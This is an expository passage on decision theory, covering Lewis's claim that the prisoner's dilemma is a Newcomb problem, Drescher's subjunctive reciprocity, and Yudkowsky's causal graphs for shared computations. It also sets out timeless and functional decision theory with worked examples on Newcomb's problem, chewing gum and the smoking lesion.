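Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the dilemma and Newcomb's problem are one and the same puzzle about rationality. He rewrote the dilemma to bring this out. Each of two separated prisoners may take $1,000 from a transparent box. A prisoner who leaves the money gets no reward for it, but the other prisoner receives $1,000,000. Lewis calls taking the thousand "ratting", because he thinks it is rational. Each prisoner knows three things:

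- She can take the thousand or leave it.
- She may also get a million, but nothing she does now affects whether she will.
- She gets the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand.

An agent facing Newcomb's problem also knows the first two facts. Instead of the third, she knows that she gets the million if and only if someone has predicted that she will leave her thousand.

Lewis removes this difference step by step. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody has to make a prediction either. The million only has to depend on some process whose outcome could support one, such as a computer that sends a pulse to a machine that dispenses money. The best process of this kind is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and see what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom copy or a pattern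 of beads on an abacus, and it might be a poor one. The easiest replica to obtain is another person in the same position, such as the other prisoner.

Lewis measures the replica's reliability by averaging the agent's confidence that it predicts correctly if she takes the thousand and her confidence that it does so if she leaves it. EDT recommends leaving the thousand when this average exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. With these sums, the threshold is 0.5005, the same as for Newcomb's boxes. Drescher's game fits the formula exactly, because defecting always adds $1 to a player's winnings and the other player's cooperation always adds $99. It is Newcomb's problem with a dollar in the transparent box and $99 or nothing in the opaque one. So *r* is 1/99 and the threshold is 0.505, as before.

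Lewis's argument doesn't favour one-boxing or two-boxing. He would take both boxes and would also defect, even if he were certain that his partner would decide as he did, because his choice wouldn't affect whether he got the million. But the argument makes it awkward to take one box while defecting against a near-copy of oneself. It also makes Newcomb's problem harder to dismiss as too far-fetched to matter, because Lewis calls prisoner's dilemmas "deplorably common in real life".

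Howard Sobel argued in 1985 that only some prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems, and Woodward denies in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem* (2006) that the dilemma is even two Newcomb problems side by side. Part of this dispute may be about the name. Lewis concedes that if the players are too unlike each other, or the thousand is worth too much relative to the million, every theory recommends ratting. He would still call such a case a version of Newcomb's problem because it has the same structure, but someone who reserves the name for cases where EDT and CDT conflict would not.

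Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, accepts Lewis's comparison and uses it to explain why one-boxing and two-boxing are both attractive. Game theory can support cooperation when the same players meet an indefinite number of times, because cooperating today can bring about the other player's cooperation tomorrow. One-boxers would then be right about a repeated Newcomb's problem, and two-boxers about a single one. This may well explain the intuitions, but it can't settle the single case against Drescher, because its answer to that case comes from the standard theory, which he disputes.

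### Helping someone who will not repay you

In *Good and Real*, Drescher calls this kind of cooperation "subjunctive reciprocity". You help because, if you did, people whose choices mirror yours would help you, whereas in ordinary reciprocity you help someone today so that she will help you tomorrow. Drescher contrasts two questions a person might ask before acting. The first, "What's in it for me?", is about the effects of the act. The second, "How would I like it if others treated me that way?", is about what would be true if the person acted that way, and Drescher holds that it can also be a question about self-interest.

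The person you help doesn't have to be the person who helps you. Suppose Anna can give money to Ben, Ben to Carla, and Carla to Anna. Each can take a dollar or leave it, and leaving it gives the next person $99. Let *q* be the probability that Carla's move matches Anna's. Anna then expects 99*q* dollars if she leaves the dollar and 100 − 99*q* if she takes it, as in the two-person game, although her choice doesn't affect Carla's money.

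Drescher thinks this kind of reason applies even if Carla will never find out what Anna did, and even if Carla has already moved and Anna knows that she has her $99. At that point EDT no longer recommends leaving the dollar, since Anna is choosing between a certain $100 and a certain $99. Drescher compares her position with that of the agent who sees the million in the transparent box and still leaves the thousand.

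The comparison with the transparent boxes is not exact. There, the simulated agent and the real one face the same question, but Carla, unlike Anna, moved without $99 in her hand. She and Anna answered the same question only if each was choosing a general rule, such as leaving the dollar whatever the others have done. Carla may also simply be kind, in which case she would have left her dollar whatever Anna was going to do.

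Drescher thinks subjunctive reciprocity resembles the Golden Rule and Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. He hopes to derive a reason for ethical behaviour from goals people already have. Yudkowsky admired the book but thought Drescher was trying to get far too much ethics out of decision theory. Subjunctive reciprocity gives you no reason to help a stranger if nobody's choice about how to treat you mirrors your choice about how to treat the stranger.

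### A player who gains by being different

Wei Dai compared the two problems in *Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post of April 2009. He later wrote that Drescher's chapter on ethics overlooks an important difference between them, and he considered this a fatal flaw. The predictor gains nothing by being wrong about you, but the other player gains a dollar if she defects while you cooperate, so she would like you to believe that her move will match yours when it won't. You could try to find out how she really reasons, but that isn't worth doing if it costs more than the $98 you gain from joint cooperation over joint defection.

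Lewis could answer that the other player's incentives affect how reliable a replica you should take her to be, and that his threshold already allows for unreliable replicas. If you still put the average reliability above 0.505 after considering her incentives, you face the same decision as in Newcomb's problem.

Incentives can also make perfect prediction impossible. Suppose that Alice will do whatever she predicts Bob will do, and Bob will do the opposite of whatever he predicts Alice will do. They can't both predict correctly, because no pair of moves fits both plans. So a writer can't stipulate that Alice and Bob are both excellent predictors of each other, although a writer can stipulate an excellent predictor of an agent who cannot see the prediction.

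In reply to Dai, Yudkowsky granted that the incentives differ and that this may complicate the dilemma. He suggested that we could count the decision to look for a way to defect as a defection, or as a probabilistic one. If you spend effort looking for a way to exploit the other player, someone who reasons as you do will be looking too, and you will probably both end up with a dollar. On this suggestion, a player who wants the other's cooperation must also refrain from looking. This is a reasonable answer if the two players are also alike in whether they look, but it doesn't help a player who refrains while the other looks.

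"Fatal" seems too strong for the game Drescher describes, since he stipulates that each player knows how competent the other is. But he also wants his account to apply to how ordinary people should treat each other. They often can't tell whether the other person reasons as they do, so Dai's objection is much stronger in their case.

### Partly shared reasoning

Drescher acknowledges that his argument requires players who are perfectly rational and know this about each other. He hopes that a weaker "would be-if" relation still holds between the choices of people with limited rationality, and that it is strong enough to justify cooperating. At the time of the talk, he knew of no entirely satisfactory treatment of the question. He later told Dai that he had come to think the book's approach to decision theory was inadequate and was rethinking the subject.

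A simple model gives an idea of how weak the relation could be. Suppose that, with probability *s*, the other player's move comes from the same reasoning as yours, so that she would make whichever move you made. Otherwise she decides on unrelated grounds and cooperates with probability *p*. The two moves are then worth:

- Cooperate: 99 × (*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*)
- Defect: 1 + 99 × (1 − *s*)*p*

The difference is 99*s* − 1, so cooperating is better if *s* is more than about 1 percent, whatever *p* is. Even if everyone who doesn't share your reasoning defects, so that *p* is zero, cooperating is worth $9.90 and defecting $1 when *s* is 10 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. With the $5, $3, $1 and $0 payoffs and *p* at one half, *s* must exceed 3/7, or about 43 percent, for cooperating to be better.

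The model gives no way to estimate *s*, and the amount of reasoning that two players share is a poor guide. They may agree at every step up to the conclusion that both will cooperate, and then one may notice that she could make an extra dollar by defecting. Matching moves don't show that the reasoning was the same, either. One player may cooperate because Drescher convinced her, and the other because her parents raised her to be nice. If the first had defected, the second would have cooperated anyway. The argument requires only that the players settle this one choice by the same few steps, which even two strangers with different tastes and histories may do.

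The two partners may not need to be correct solvers. Lewis remarks that partners can be alike because they are prone to the same kinds of irrationality. Suppose both always make such choices by the same faulty rule. Drescher's argument from correctness doesn't cover them, but if the rule had led one to a different move, it presumably would have led the other to that move too. This suggests that the relation depends on a shared way of deciding, which is much less demanding than superrationality.

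The relation is also vague, because whether it holds can depend on how we describe the players' problems. Suppose that joint cooperation would bring one player $99 and the other $99,000. We could say that both are working on the same problem, namely what to do when mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, so the answer one reaches is the answer for both. But if we treat each player's payoffs as part of the problem, they are working on separate problems, and one player's answer implies nothing about the other's. Drescher's argument supports cooperation only under the first description, and the payoffs alone don't show which description is right.

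## How can a causal graph represent a computation that two systems share?

If two players make the same move because they reason through the same steps, a model of their situation must represent the result of that reasoning. The causal graphs of Newcomb's problem and the gum case include physical conditions, namely the agent's state of mind or genes, but no variable for the answer that the agent's reasoning will reach. Yudkowsky argues that causal graphs need such variables even when nobody is making a decision, and his first example is a pair of calculators.

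### Two calculators

A factory makes two calculators, and someone sets both to work out 678 × 987. One goes to Mongolia and the other to Neptune, and each will display its result at five o'clock on Tuesday. No signal can pass between them in time, even at the speed of light. Beforehand, you inspect both transistor by transistor and confirm that each will multiply the numbers correctly. You don't do the multiplication yourself, but someone you trust tells you that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and you have no idea which.

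An ordinary causal graph of this situation has five variables: the factory, the internal state of each calculator before five o'clock, and the two displays. The factory influences both internal states, and each internal state influences its own display. You have inspected both internal states, so you know the direct cause of each display. By the Markov condition, the two displays should now be independent.

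You give probability 0.5 to 669186 appearing in Mongolia and 0.5 to 669168 appearing on Neptune. If the displays are independent, as in this graph, the probability of getting both is 0.25. The opposite mismatch also has probability 0.25, so the graph implies that two working calculators have a 0.5 probability of disagreeing about a product. You would actually give each mismatch a probability near zero, allowing for a rare error such as one caused by a cosmic ray.

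Yudkowsky uses bets to show that these are your real beliefs. You would gladly pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if Mongolia shows 669186, and another $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if Neptune shows 669168. You wouldn't pay ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 if both happen, although it would be worth $25 if the displays were independent. You would pay $2 for a ticket that wins $2.10 if either happens, because one of them almost certainly will. That ticket would be worth only about $1.58 if the displays were independent.

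The sealed envelopes in Mongolia and on Neptune caused the same kind of failure, but there you could have removed the correlation by opening an envelope. Once you know the number inside, learning one sum gives you no further information about the other. With the calculators, the correlation remains even after you have examined everything physical. You are uncertain only because you haven't worked out a consequence of facts you already have, which is what *logical uncertainty* means.

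Yudkowsky's remedy is a new node for the result of the computation, with an arrow to each display:

- Result ← 669186 or 669168, with probability 0.5 each
- Mongolian display ← *f*(Result, state of the Mongolian calculator)
- Neptunian display ← *g*(Result, state of the Neptunian calculator)

Each display still has an even chance of showing 669186, but now both show the same number. The Markov condition holds again because the displays are independent given the result and the internal states.

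The node stands for a fully specified computation, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from an algorithm, or template. "Multiply by 987" is an algorithm whose output depends on its input, while 678 × 987 is a computation with the same output wherever it is carried out. You can't observe this output directly, only learn it from a physical system that does the multiplication, such as a calculator, a brain, or pencil and paper. If a calculator shows 669186, you can infer that doing the multiplication mentally or on paper will give the same result.

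The node also gives sensible results when machines make errors. Yudkowsky's forum post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes three calculators working out 123 × 456. Two show 56,088 and the third shows 56,086, so the third has probably made an error. For the earlier product, suppose each of three calculators is right 95 percent of the time and otherwise shows the other candidate. If two show 669186 and one shows 669168, the differing result cancels one of the other two, and you should be 95 percent confident of 669186. The same reasoning applies to three fairly reliable witnesses to a single event.

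### Can one refuse the node?

A modeller could instead keep the original graph and let its error terms depend on each other. Causal modellers sometimes represent this with a dashed line between two variables. A model with a dashed line between the displays could match your beliefs exactly, if the modeller gives probability 0.5 to both displays showing 669186 and 0.5 to both showing 669168. So the calculator example shows only that a graph satisfying the Markov condition must contain some further common parent of the displays, not that every adequate model must contain a computation node.

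Yudkowsky prefers the node because the dashed line leaves the correlation unexplained. He points out that if two coins far apart landed the same way on a thousand flips in a row, nobody would accept the correlation as unexplained. The node also makes the graph simpler. Ten calculators computing the same product need one node with ten arrows, whereas connecting them with dashed lines would take 45, one for each pair.

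These advantages are a matter of convenience when the models are used only for prediction. The two models differ more seriously once someone intervenes, because an intervention needs a variable to set. Suppose a modeller draws a dashed line between an agent's choice and a predictor's forecast. Setting the choice leaves the forecast unchanged, and the graph contains no other variable the agent could set to affect both. A model with a common parent gives the same probabilities before any intervention, but the parent is a variable that can be set to affect both the choice and the forecast.

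Another way to refuse the node is to deny that mathematical facts have probabilities. The product of 678 and 987 is a fixed number, so on this view it makes no sense to say that it has a 50 percent chance of being 669186. Yudkowsky replies that a die roll already written down in a sealed envelope is fixed too, and we still give each number a probability of one in six. He also imagines a forced choice between two gambles. In one, you are shot if the product is 669186. In the other, you are shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times running, which will kill you 15 times out of 16. Someone with no time to multiply should choose the gamble on the product. (The product is in fact 669186, so she would die, but it was still the sensible choice.)

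A more technical version of the complaint is harder to answer. The standard axioms of probability give every logical truth probability 1, including the correct product, which follows from the rules of arithmetic. Yudkowsky appeals to the *Dutch book* argument that an opponent can sell you a set of bets guaranteed to lose money if your probabilities violate the axioms. But this argument also counts against giving 0.5 to each candidate, because an opponent who has done the multiplication can charge you 50 cents for a ticket on 669168 that is bound to lose.

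Strictly speaking, ordinary probability theory describes reasoners who already know everything that follows from what they know. Yudkowsky agrees that such a reasoner would never be uncertain about a calculation. For everyone else he sees no alternative to probabilities, because an expected utility calculation needs a number for each degree of belief. He doesn't explain how to find these numbers, and suggests asking a human mathematician for now. This gap matters little in the calculator example, because any substitute for probability would also have to treat a mismatch as nearly impossible.

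### Uncertainty that behaves like a cause

Yudkowsky claims only that our *uncertainty* about a computation behaves like uncertainty about a cause. This uncertainty makes the displays depend on each other, we can reason from one display up to the node and down to the other, and knowing the node's value screens off the displays from each other. He warns against reading an arrow from a product to a screen on Neptune to mean that arithmetic physically lights up the screen. Although he calls the node's value the "Platonic output", he doesn't claim that the computation exists somewhere outside space and time. He notes that fundamental physics has no such thing as a calculator either, but a node labelled "calculator" can still help us predict what we will see.

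This caution avoids a dispute about metaphysics, but it limits the example to inference. Surgery, which means setting a variable by hand, is a further step. Pearl's followers usually use it for something an experimenter could do, such as switching on a sprinkler, but nobody can set the product of 678 and 987 to 669168. Even if the node behaves like a cause when we make predictions, we still need a reason to choose as though we could set it. Yudkowsky finds one in the special case where the computation is the agent's own decision.

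### A node for one's own decision

Yudkowsky gives Newcomb's problem a mechanism much like Drescher's. He imagines an agent, Andy, whose mind runs on hardware that someone can copy exactly. At 7 a.m. the experimenter copies Andy and his surroundings, then fills the opaque box or leaves it empty depending on what the copy chooses. Andy himself chooses at 8 a.m.

Suppose you have inspected Andy completely at seven but cannot work out what he will do. As with the calculators, you know the starting state of two physical processes and expect their outputs to match, but you don't know what those outputs are. By the same argument, your graph needs a node for the result of Andy's deliberation, with one arrow to what the copy does and another to what Andy does at eight.

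This casts doubt on Eells's use of the tickle defence to recommend two boxes. The calculator example shows that complete knowledge of a starting state need not screen off two outputs from each other. It screens them off only for someone who also knows what follows from that state, and an agent who is still deliberating doesn't yet know what follows from her own.

Yudkowsky then imagines a causal theorist called Bob, who watches a thousand of these games. Whenever a player takes one box, Bob correctly expects it to be full. When Bob plays, he cuts his own choice off from its causes and concludes that the box is just as likely to be full whichever option he takes. He is now using a different graph for himself than he used for the thousand other players. He is also imagining that he and his copy could run the same computation and get different answers, which is like imagining that 678 × 987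 is 669186 in Mongolia and 669168 on Neptune.

A causal theorist can reply that we imagine a break in the usual connections whenever we model an intervention. Switching on the sprinkler breaks its connection with the season, and nobody objects to that. To test the effect of the choice of boxes, we should imagine an outside force, unknown to the predictor, pressing the button for one box. The box would still hold whatever the predictor had put in it.

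Yudkowsky answers that surgery on an act is reliable only if whatever sets the act is unrelated to the other causes. Medical researchers assign drugs to patients by coin flip because doctors' own decisions depend on facts about the patients. Someone testing whether a wet sidewalk causes rain might wait for the rain to stop before starting, without realising that this spoils the experiment by making its timing depend on the weather. In Newcomb's problem, Andy's deliberation determines his choice, and the experimenter has a copy of that deliberation. Yudkowsky therefore performs the surgery on the result of the deliberation instead of on the act.

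Yudkowsky's argument doesn't refute CDT, because researchers need coin flips to find out what a drug does, while Bob already knows that his choice doesn't put money in the boxes. But the argument does show that an outside force and a deliberating agent are different cases. By imagining the outside force, Bob can work out what would happen if something other than his reasoning moved his hand, but he wants to know what he should conclude by reasoning.

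### The rules of TDT and FDT

In its shortest form, timeless decision theory (TDT) tells you to choose as though you controlled the output of the computation you are carrying out, wherever anyone carries it out or simulates it. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* breaks this down into three steps:

- Draw a causal graph that includes nodes for the unknown results of known computations.
- Take into account everything you know about the state in which your decision computation started.
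- Evaluate each option by surgery on the node for that computation's result.

The rule can be written as follows:

- TDT: choose the act *A* with the highest sum over outcomes *O* of utility(*O*) × *P*(this computation yields *A* □→ *O* | rest of universe)

The sign □→ means "if this were so, that would be so". You evaluate it by setting the computation's node to *A* and recomputing everything downstream. "This computation" refers to the calculation that the formula itself describes. "Rest of universe" covers everything else you know, including how the calculation started.

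Surgery on the decision node also prevents errors that can arise from reasoning backwards. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* gives the example of an agent with numbered acts, each worth its own number. After working out that act 7 is worth 7, she considers act 6 and reasons, "I always choose the best act, so if I chose act 6, it would have to be worth at least 7." Act 6 is worth only 6, and her mistake was to infer something about her reasons from a supposed decision. If she cuts the arrows into the decision node, she can only reason forwards from the decision to its results.

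In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) restate the theory in terms of mathematical functions. They define *subjunctive dependence* as the dependence of two physical systems' behaviour on a function that both compute. Two calculators doing the same sum have this dependence even if they are on opposite sides of the universe and were built by species that never met. It doesn't extend to coincidences, such as a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both being pink, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if someone had bought a green one in Paris.

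The definition doesn't require the two systems to go through the same steps. Yudkowsky recalls the story of a teacher who told the young Gauss to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, and Gauss saw at once that the answer was 5050. A predictor might find a similar shortcut to an agent's decision without simulating her neuron by neuron.

Subjunctive dependence in this sense is narrower than Drescher's subjunctive relation, which doesn't require a shared function. But Yudkowsky and Soares also use their term more loosely. They say that causal dependence is a special case of it, and give the example of a scribe who copies what a calculator displays. She would write something different if the display were different, but she isn't computing the sum, so their definition doesn't cover her as it does the two calculators. A causal graph has to represent her dependence on the calculator with ordinary causal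 arrows.

In functional decision theory (FDT), the agent chooses the output of her decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares give formulas for CDT and FDT that are alike except in what the agent sets and how she uses her observations:

- CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* that maximises E(*V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)
- FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* that maximises E(*V* | do("FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*)" = *a*))

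The symbols have these meanings:

- *P* is the agent's probability distribution over the variables.
- *G* is her graph. In FDT, it has arrows from the results of computations as well as from physical causes.
- *x* is what she has observed, and OBS is the variable for her observations.
- *a* is one of the available acts, and ACT is the variable for what her body does.
- *V* is the utility of the outcome, and E is its expected value.
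- do( ) stands for surgery on the variable in brackets.
- "FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*)", in quotation marks, is the name of a variable in her graph. It stands for whatever the FDT procedure returns when given *P*, *G* and *x*. (Yudkowsky and Soares use underlining instead of quotation marks.)

The agent's model therefore contains a variable for the output of the calculation she is doing at that moment. This is no more paradoxical than having a variable for 678 × 987 before working it out, because she can name the output without knowing it. The formulas also differ in that CDT conditions on what the agent sees, whereas in FDT what she sees determines which variable she sets. This makes no difference in the opaque-box and gum cases, where she sees nothing relevant before she chooses.

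The graph *G* is an input to the formula, like the causal graph in CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how to construct it. They mention a version that would not need a graph, but it would require a definition of what it means to suppose a mathematical sentence true. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes FDT as a version of CDT that chooses a decision rule rather than an act and uses a logical notion of causality instead of a physical one. It adds that this would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

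### Newcomb's problem recalculated

Yudkowsky and Soares work through the problem with an agent called Fiona, who follows their formula. If "decision" is short for the variable that she sets, the arrows in her graph run like this:

- decision → choice → payoff
- decision → prediction → contents of the box → payoff

The prediction also has an error term, which makes it wrong 1 percent of the time. (Yudkowsky draws this arrow from decision to prediction for imperfect predictors too, but calls his reasons for doing so somewhat ad hoc.)

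Fiona first sets the decision to "one box" and recomputes everything downstream. Her body takes one box, and the predictor foresees this with probability 0.99, so the box is full with the same probability. Then she sets the decision to "two boxes". Her body takes both, and the box is full only if the predictor has made a mistake, which has probability 0.01. The expected payoff is $990,000 for deciding on one box and $11,000 for deciding on two, so she takes one box. Under CDT she would have set the choice instead of the decision, and taken both.

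EDT gives Fiona the same two figures by conditioning on the act, but EDT and FDT can recommend different acts in other problems, even ones without a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she decided, and she must then pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. Suppose she is almost certain that she will take the $1. Under EDT, taking the $100 would be strong evidence of a cosmic ray and would leave her about $900 worse off, so she takes the $1. Under FDT, she sets the decision to "$100", which doesn't change the probability of a cosmic ray. That option is therefore worth nearly $100, and she takes it.

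Fiona knows how she makes decisions, so she can be almost sure that she will take one box and that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives her no reason to take both, because when she considers doing so, she supposes that her decision procedure returns "two boxes". The predictor studied that procedure, so under this supposition the box is probably empty. Her confidence that it is full depends on her taking one box, so it doesn't hold when she supposes that she takes two. Drescher gave much the same answer about the transparent boxes, but Fiona has a calculation to support hers.

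Cutting the graph at the choice can also lead an agent into bad bets. Yudkowsky supposes that the opaque box has been full on 63 of the last 100 occasions, and that a causal agent doesn't yet know what he will choose. A third button takes both boxes and also places a $100 bet that pays $500 if the opaque box is full. If the agent gives the box a 63 percent chance of being full whatever he does, he expects to gain $215 from the bet. But a reliable predictor will have foreseen that he takes both boxes, so the box will be empty and he will lose his $100. He can avoid the bet by working out in advance that he will take both boxes, as careful causal theorists would advise. Fiona doesn't need this precaution, because she works out the likely contents separately for each option.

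### Chewing gum recalculated

The gum problem has a different graph once it includes the decision:

- decision → chewing → life or death
- gene → chewing
- gene → susceptibility → life or death

Both the gene and the decision influence whether the agent chews. The arrow from the gene reflects its influence on which people end up chewing, and no arrow runs from the decision to the gene. So if her chance of having the gene is 50 percent before she sets the decision, it is 50 percent afterwards, whichever way she sets it. Assuming that she acts as she decides, her risks of dying are:

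- Decision set to chew: 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5%
- Decision set to abstain: 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

She chews the gum. CDT gives the same figures, because every relevant effect of the decision is also an effect of the act. A single rule now recommends both taking one box in Newcomb's problem and chewing the gum.

Nozick asked one-boxers why they abandon dominance for the boxes but follow it in cases like this one. The graphs suggest that dominance is a good guide only if switching options leaves the circumstances unchanged. The agent's genes stay the same whether she decides to chew or abstain, but the contents of the box would probably be different if she took two boxes instead of one. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, every way of supposing an act comes with its own notion of dominance, so a two-boxer who appeals to dominance has already assumed that we should suppose the act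 and hold the prediction fixed. The difference between the two cases also matters at eight o'clock, after the predictor has gone, because the agent still hasn't finished the computation that both the prediction and the choice depend on.

*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* quotes a critic who wonders whether the theory just postulates one-boxing when it assumes that changing one instance of a computation changes the others. In terms of the graph, the worry is that the modeller has simply drawn the arrows that give the desired answers. Yudkowsky's reply uses the calculators and amounts to a test that doesn't mention what anyone ought to choose. The test is whether the correlation remains after someone has inspected everything physical about the starting point without working out what follows from it.

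The two problems give different results on this test. If you know exactly how Andy and his copy started out, but not what they will decide, you can still infer that the box is full when you learn that Andy took one box. But you learn nothing more about a person's genes or her susceptibility to abscesses from the fact that she chewed if you already know both exactly. So a graph that satisfies the Markov condition needs a computation node above both the choice and the prediction, but not one above both the chewing and the gene.

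This is a good answer to the objection that the arrows are drawn just to get the desired result. It doesn't fully answer Nozick, because a two-boxer can use the node for prediction and still refuse to treat it as something she controls.

Suppose the story is changed so that a geneticist simulates each embryo's adult decisions and inserts CGTA if she foresees that the person will decide to chew gum. As a result, 95 percent of those who decide to chew have the gene, and 5 percent of those who decide to abstain. The gene is now downstream of the decision, just as the contents of the box are. Setting the decision to "chew" gives a death rate of about 85 percent, and setting it to "abstain" gives about 15 percent, so Fiona would abstain. The gene is the same physical thing and does the same harm in both versions, so the answer changes only because the gene is now inserted on the basis of a forecast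 of the decision.

### How the gene may influence the decision

The calculation for the gum assumes that the gene isn't downstream of the decision. It also makes an assumption about how the gene leads people to chew, which in the simplest version is by giving them a craving they can notice. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* treats this craving, Eells's "tickle", as one of the known conditions from which the decision computation starts, so the agent takes it into account before any surgery. If the craving raises her probability of having the gene to 95 percent, her risk is about 85 percent if she chews and about 95 percent if she abstains. She still chews, because surgery on the decision leaves the probability of the gene at 95 percent for both options.

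EDT needs the tickle to reach this answer, but TDT and FDT don't need it in the original gum case, because the gum protects people with and without the gene. They do need it when the best act depends on whether one has the gene, because they must then get that probability right. Suppose the gum protects carriers as before but harms everyone else, so that 14 percent of non-carriers die if they chew and 11 percent if they don't. Chewing is then worthwhile only if the chance of having the gene is above 3/13, or about 23 percent. Suppose also that 10 percent of the population has the gene, but 60 percent of people with the craving have it. Someone who notices her craving should chew, since this lowers her risk by 4.8 percentage points. If she overlooked the craving and used the 10 percent figure, she would abstain.

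According to the 2009 forum post, TDT as it then stood did not cover the case where she can't detect the gene's influence at all. In his later paper, Yudkowsky proposes that the gene determines which of two computations controls a person's behaviour. In his example, people without the gene reason as EDT recommends and avoid gum, while people with it reason in some other way and chew. The graph therefore has an arrow from the gene to the act, but none from the gene to either computation's result, because a gene can't change what a given computation yields any more than it can change the product of 678 and 987.

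Suppose a carrier thinks, "If only I decided to abstain, I would probably lack the gene." On this graph, she is mistaken, because if her computation yielded "abstain", every other carrier's would too. Carriers and non-carriers would then both avoid gum, so abstaining would no longer be a sign of lacking the gene, and more carriers would get abscesses.

Yudkowsky and Soares do the same for the *smoking lesion*, a problem similar to the gum case. A lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them a fatal cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to someone with the lesion, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. People with the lesion have a 1 percent chance of avoiding the cancer, and people without the lesion have a 99 percent chance. Fiona can't tell whether she has the lesion, or even whether she likes smoking. Her graph therefore contains two decision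 functions, one for each set of preferences, and the lesion determines which one controls her act.

Suppose she has the lesion but doesn't know it, and let *p* be her probability of having it. Let *q* be her probability that the other function, the one she would have without the lesion, yields "smoke". When she sets the output of her own function, the two options are worth:

- Smoke: *p* × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)
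- Refrain: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

Smoking is better by *p* × $1,000, or $500 if *p* is one half. The gain is less than $1,000 because, if she lacks the lesion, the other function determines her act and the one she is setting has no effect.

The calculation gives the answer most people want, but only for an agent who has to compute the value of smoking without knowing whether she likes it, which Eells complained is unrealistic. Yudkowsky and Soares agree and add that the problem is unfair to EDT. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The correlation can exist only if other people decide differently from the agent, and then their statistics aren't a reliable guide to her case. Yudkowsky raises a similar difficulty about the gum, since in a population of causal theorists everyone would start chewing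 as soon as the death rates were published, whether or not they had the gene. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers stop using the smoking lesion problem.

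## Is a causal graph needed to evaluate the choice?

To compare her options, an agent has to suppose that she chooses each one and work out what else would be true. The strongest argument for causal graphs is that the simplest method of doing this fails even in trivial decisions. In that method, she adds the supposition to everything she knows and draws every conclusion that logic allows.

### Inferring too much

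In Drescher's example, the agent with the numbered acts made this mistake when she supposed that she chose act 6 (A6) and inferred that it must be worth at least as much as act 7 (A7). Every step of her inference is valid, but she also knows that A6 is worth only 6. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so she could also prove that A6 is worth a million and choose it for that reason.

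The inference would be reasonable if she were learning of a decision she had already made. In the comments on *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky imagines that you briefly lose your memory after choosing, and someone you trust tells you that you chose A6. You should then conclude that you had calculated a higher value for A6 than for A7. But before you choose, you are relying on those values to decide, and you can't revise them by supposing you have made a particular choice.

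Yudkowsky mentions a similar mistake about crossing a road. A careful pedestrian might reason, "I cross only when it is safe, so if I cross, it will be safe." Suppose a car is coming half the time, and for years she has looked first and crossed only when the road was clear. If, before looking, she conditions on crossing, the probability of a clear road rises from 50 to 100 percent, and she steps out. But her record was good only because she used to look, and without looking she will meet a car half the time.

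Surgery on the decision blocks both inferences. The arrows in the two graphs run like this:

- Numbered acts: values of the acts → decision → payoff, and values of the acts → payoff
- Road: traffic → what she sees → decision → crossing → injury, and traffic → injury

After the surgery, A6 is still worth 6. Setting the decision to "cross" leaves the probability of a car at 50 percent, so the risk of injury rises.

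CDT's surgery on the act would block them too, but it would also leave any prediction of the decision unchanged. Yudkowsky adds that the cut may be needed to stop an infinite regress. To infer its own grounds from its own output, a formula would have to model itself computing that output, and so on without end. He suggests this may be why deciding involves counterfactuals at all.

### Choosing which facts to ignore

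Drescher used the numbered acts to introduce his own proposal, metacircular decision theory, which has no graph. The agent first chooses which facts to leave out when she draws inferences from a supposed act. She judges each selection of facts by the outcome she would get if she used it to evaluate her options. She repeats the procedure until her choice stops changing. With the numbered acts, she does well to leave out the fact that she always chooses the best. A6 is then worth 6, A7 is worth 7, and she takes the best act available.

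Yudkowsky objected that the agent can't judge a selection of facts by its outcome unless she already has a way of working out what would happen if she used it. Suppose she starts with CDT at seven in the morning and asks whether she should take predictions of her choices into account. She concludes that she should for predictors who will examine her after seven, because changing her reasoning now will affect what they find, but not for predictors who have already examined her. So she adopts a mixed rule, using TDT for predictors who examine her later and CDT for the rest. When she evaluates this rule by its own standard, she finds no reason to change it, and the procedure stops. An agent who started from another theory might stop at a different rule, or cycle among rules without stopping.

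*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) gives a simple case of the same kind. An agent who follows CDT is about to be duplicated and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the duplicate, with 2 points each for joint cooperation and 1 each for joint defection. Before the duplication, she would turn herself into a cooperator, because the duplicate will inherit the change. Afterwards, each treats the other's character as fixed, so neither changes and both defect. The agent's preferences stay the same, but her verdict on the change depends on whether she considers it before or after the duplication.

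Drescher later called his proposal hastily specified and too simple-minded to be correct. He still thought the numbered acts showed that, in general, an agent has to specify what to hold fixed, and that each way of doing so gives "if" a different sense. The metacircular procedure was meant to let the agent find the right sense for herself, but Yudkowsky objects that she needs a sense of "if" before she can begin the procedure.

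### Running the world with a different answer

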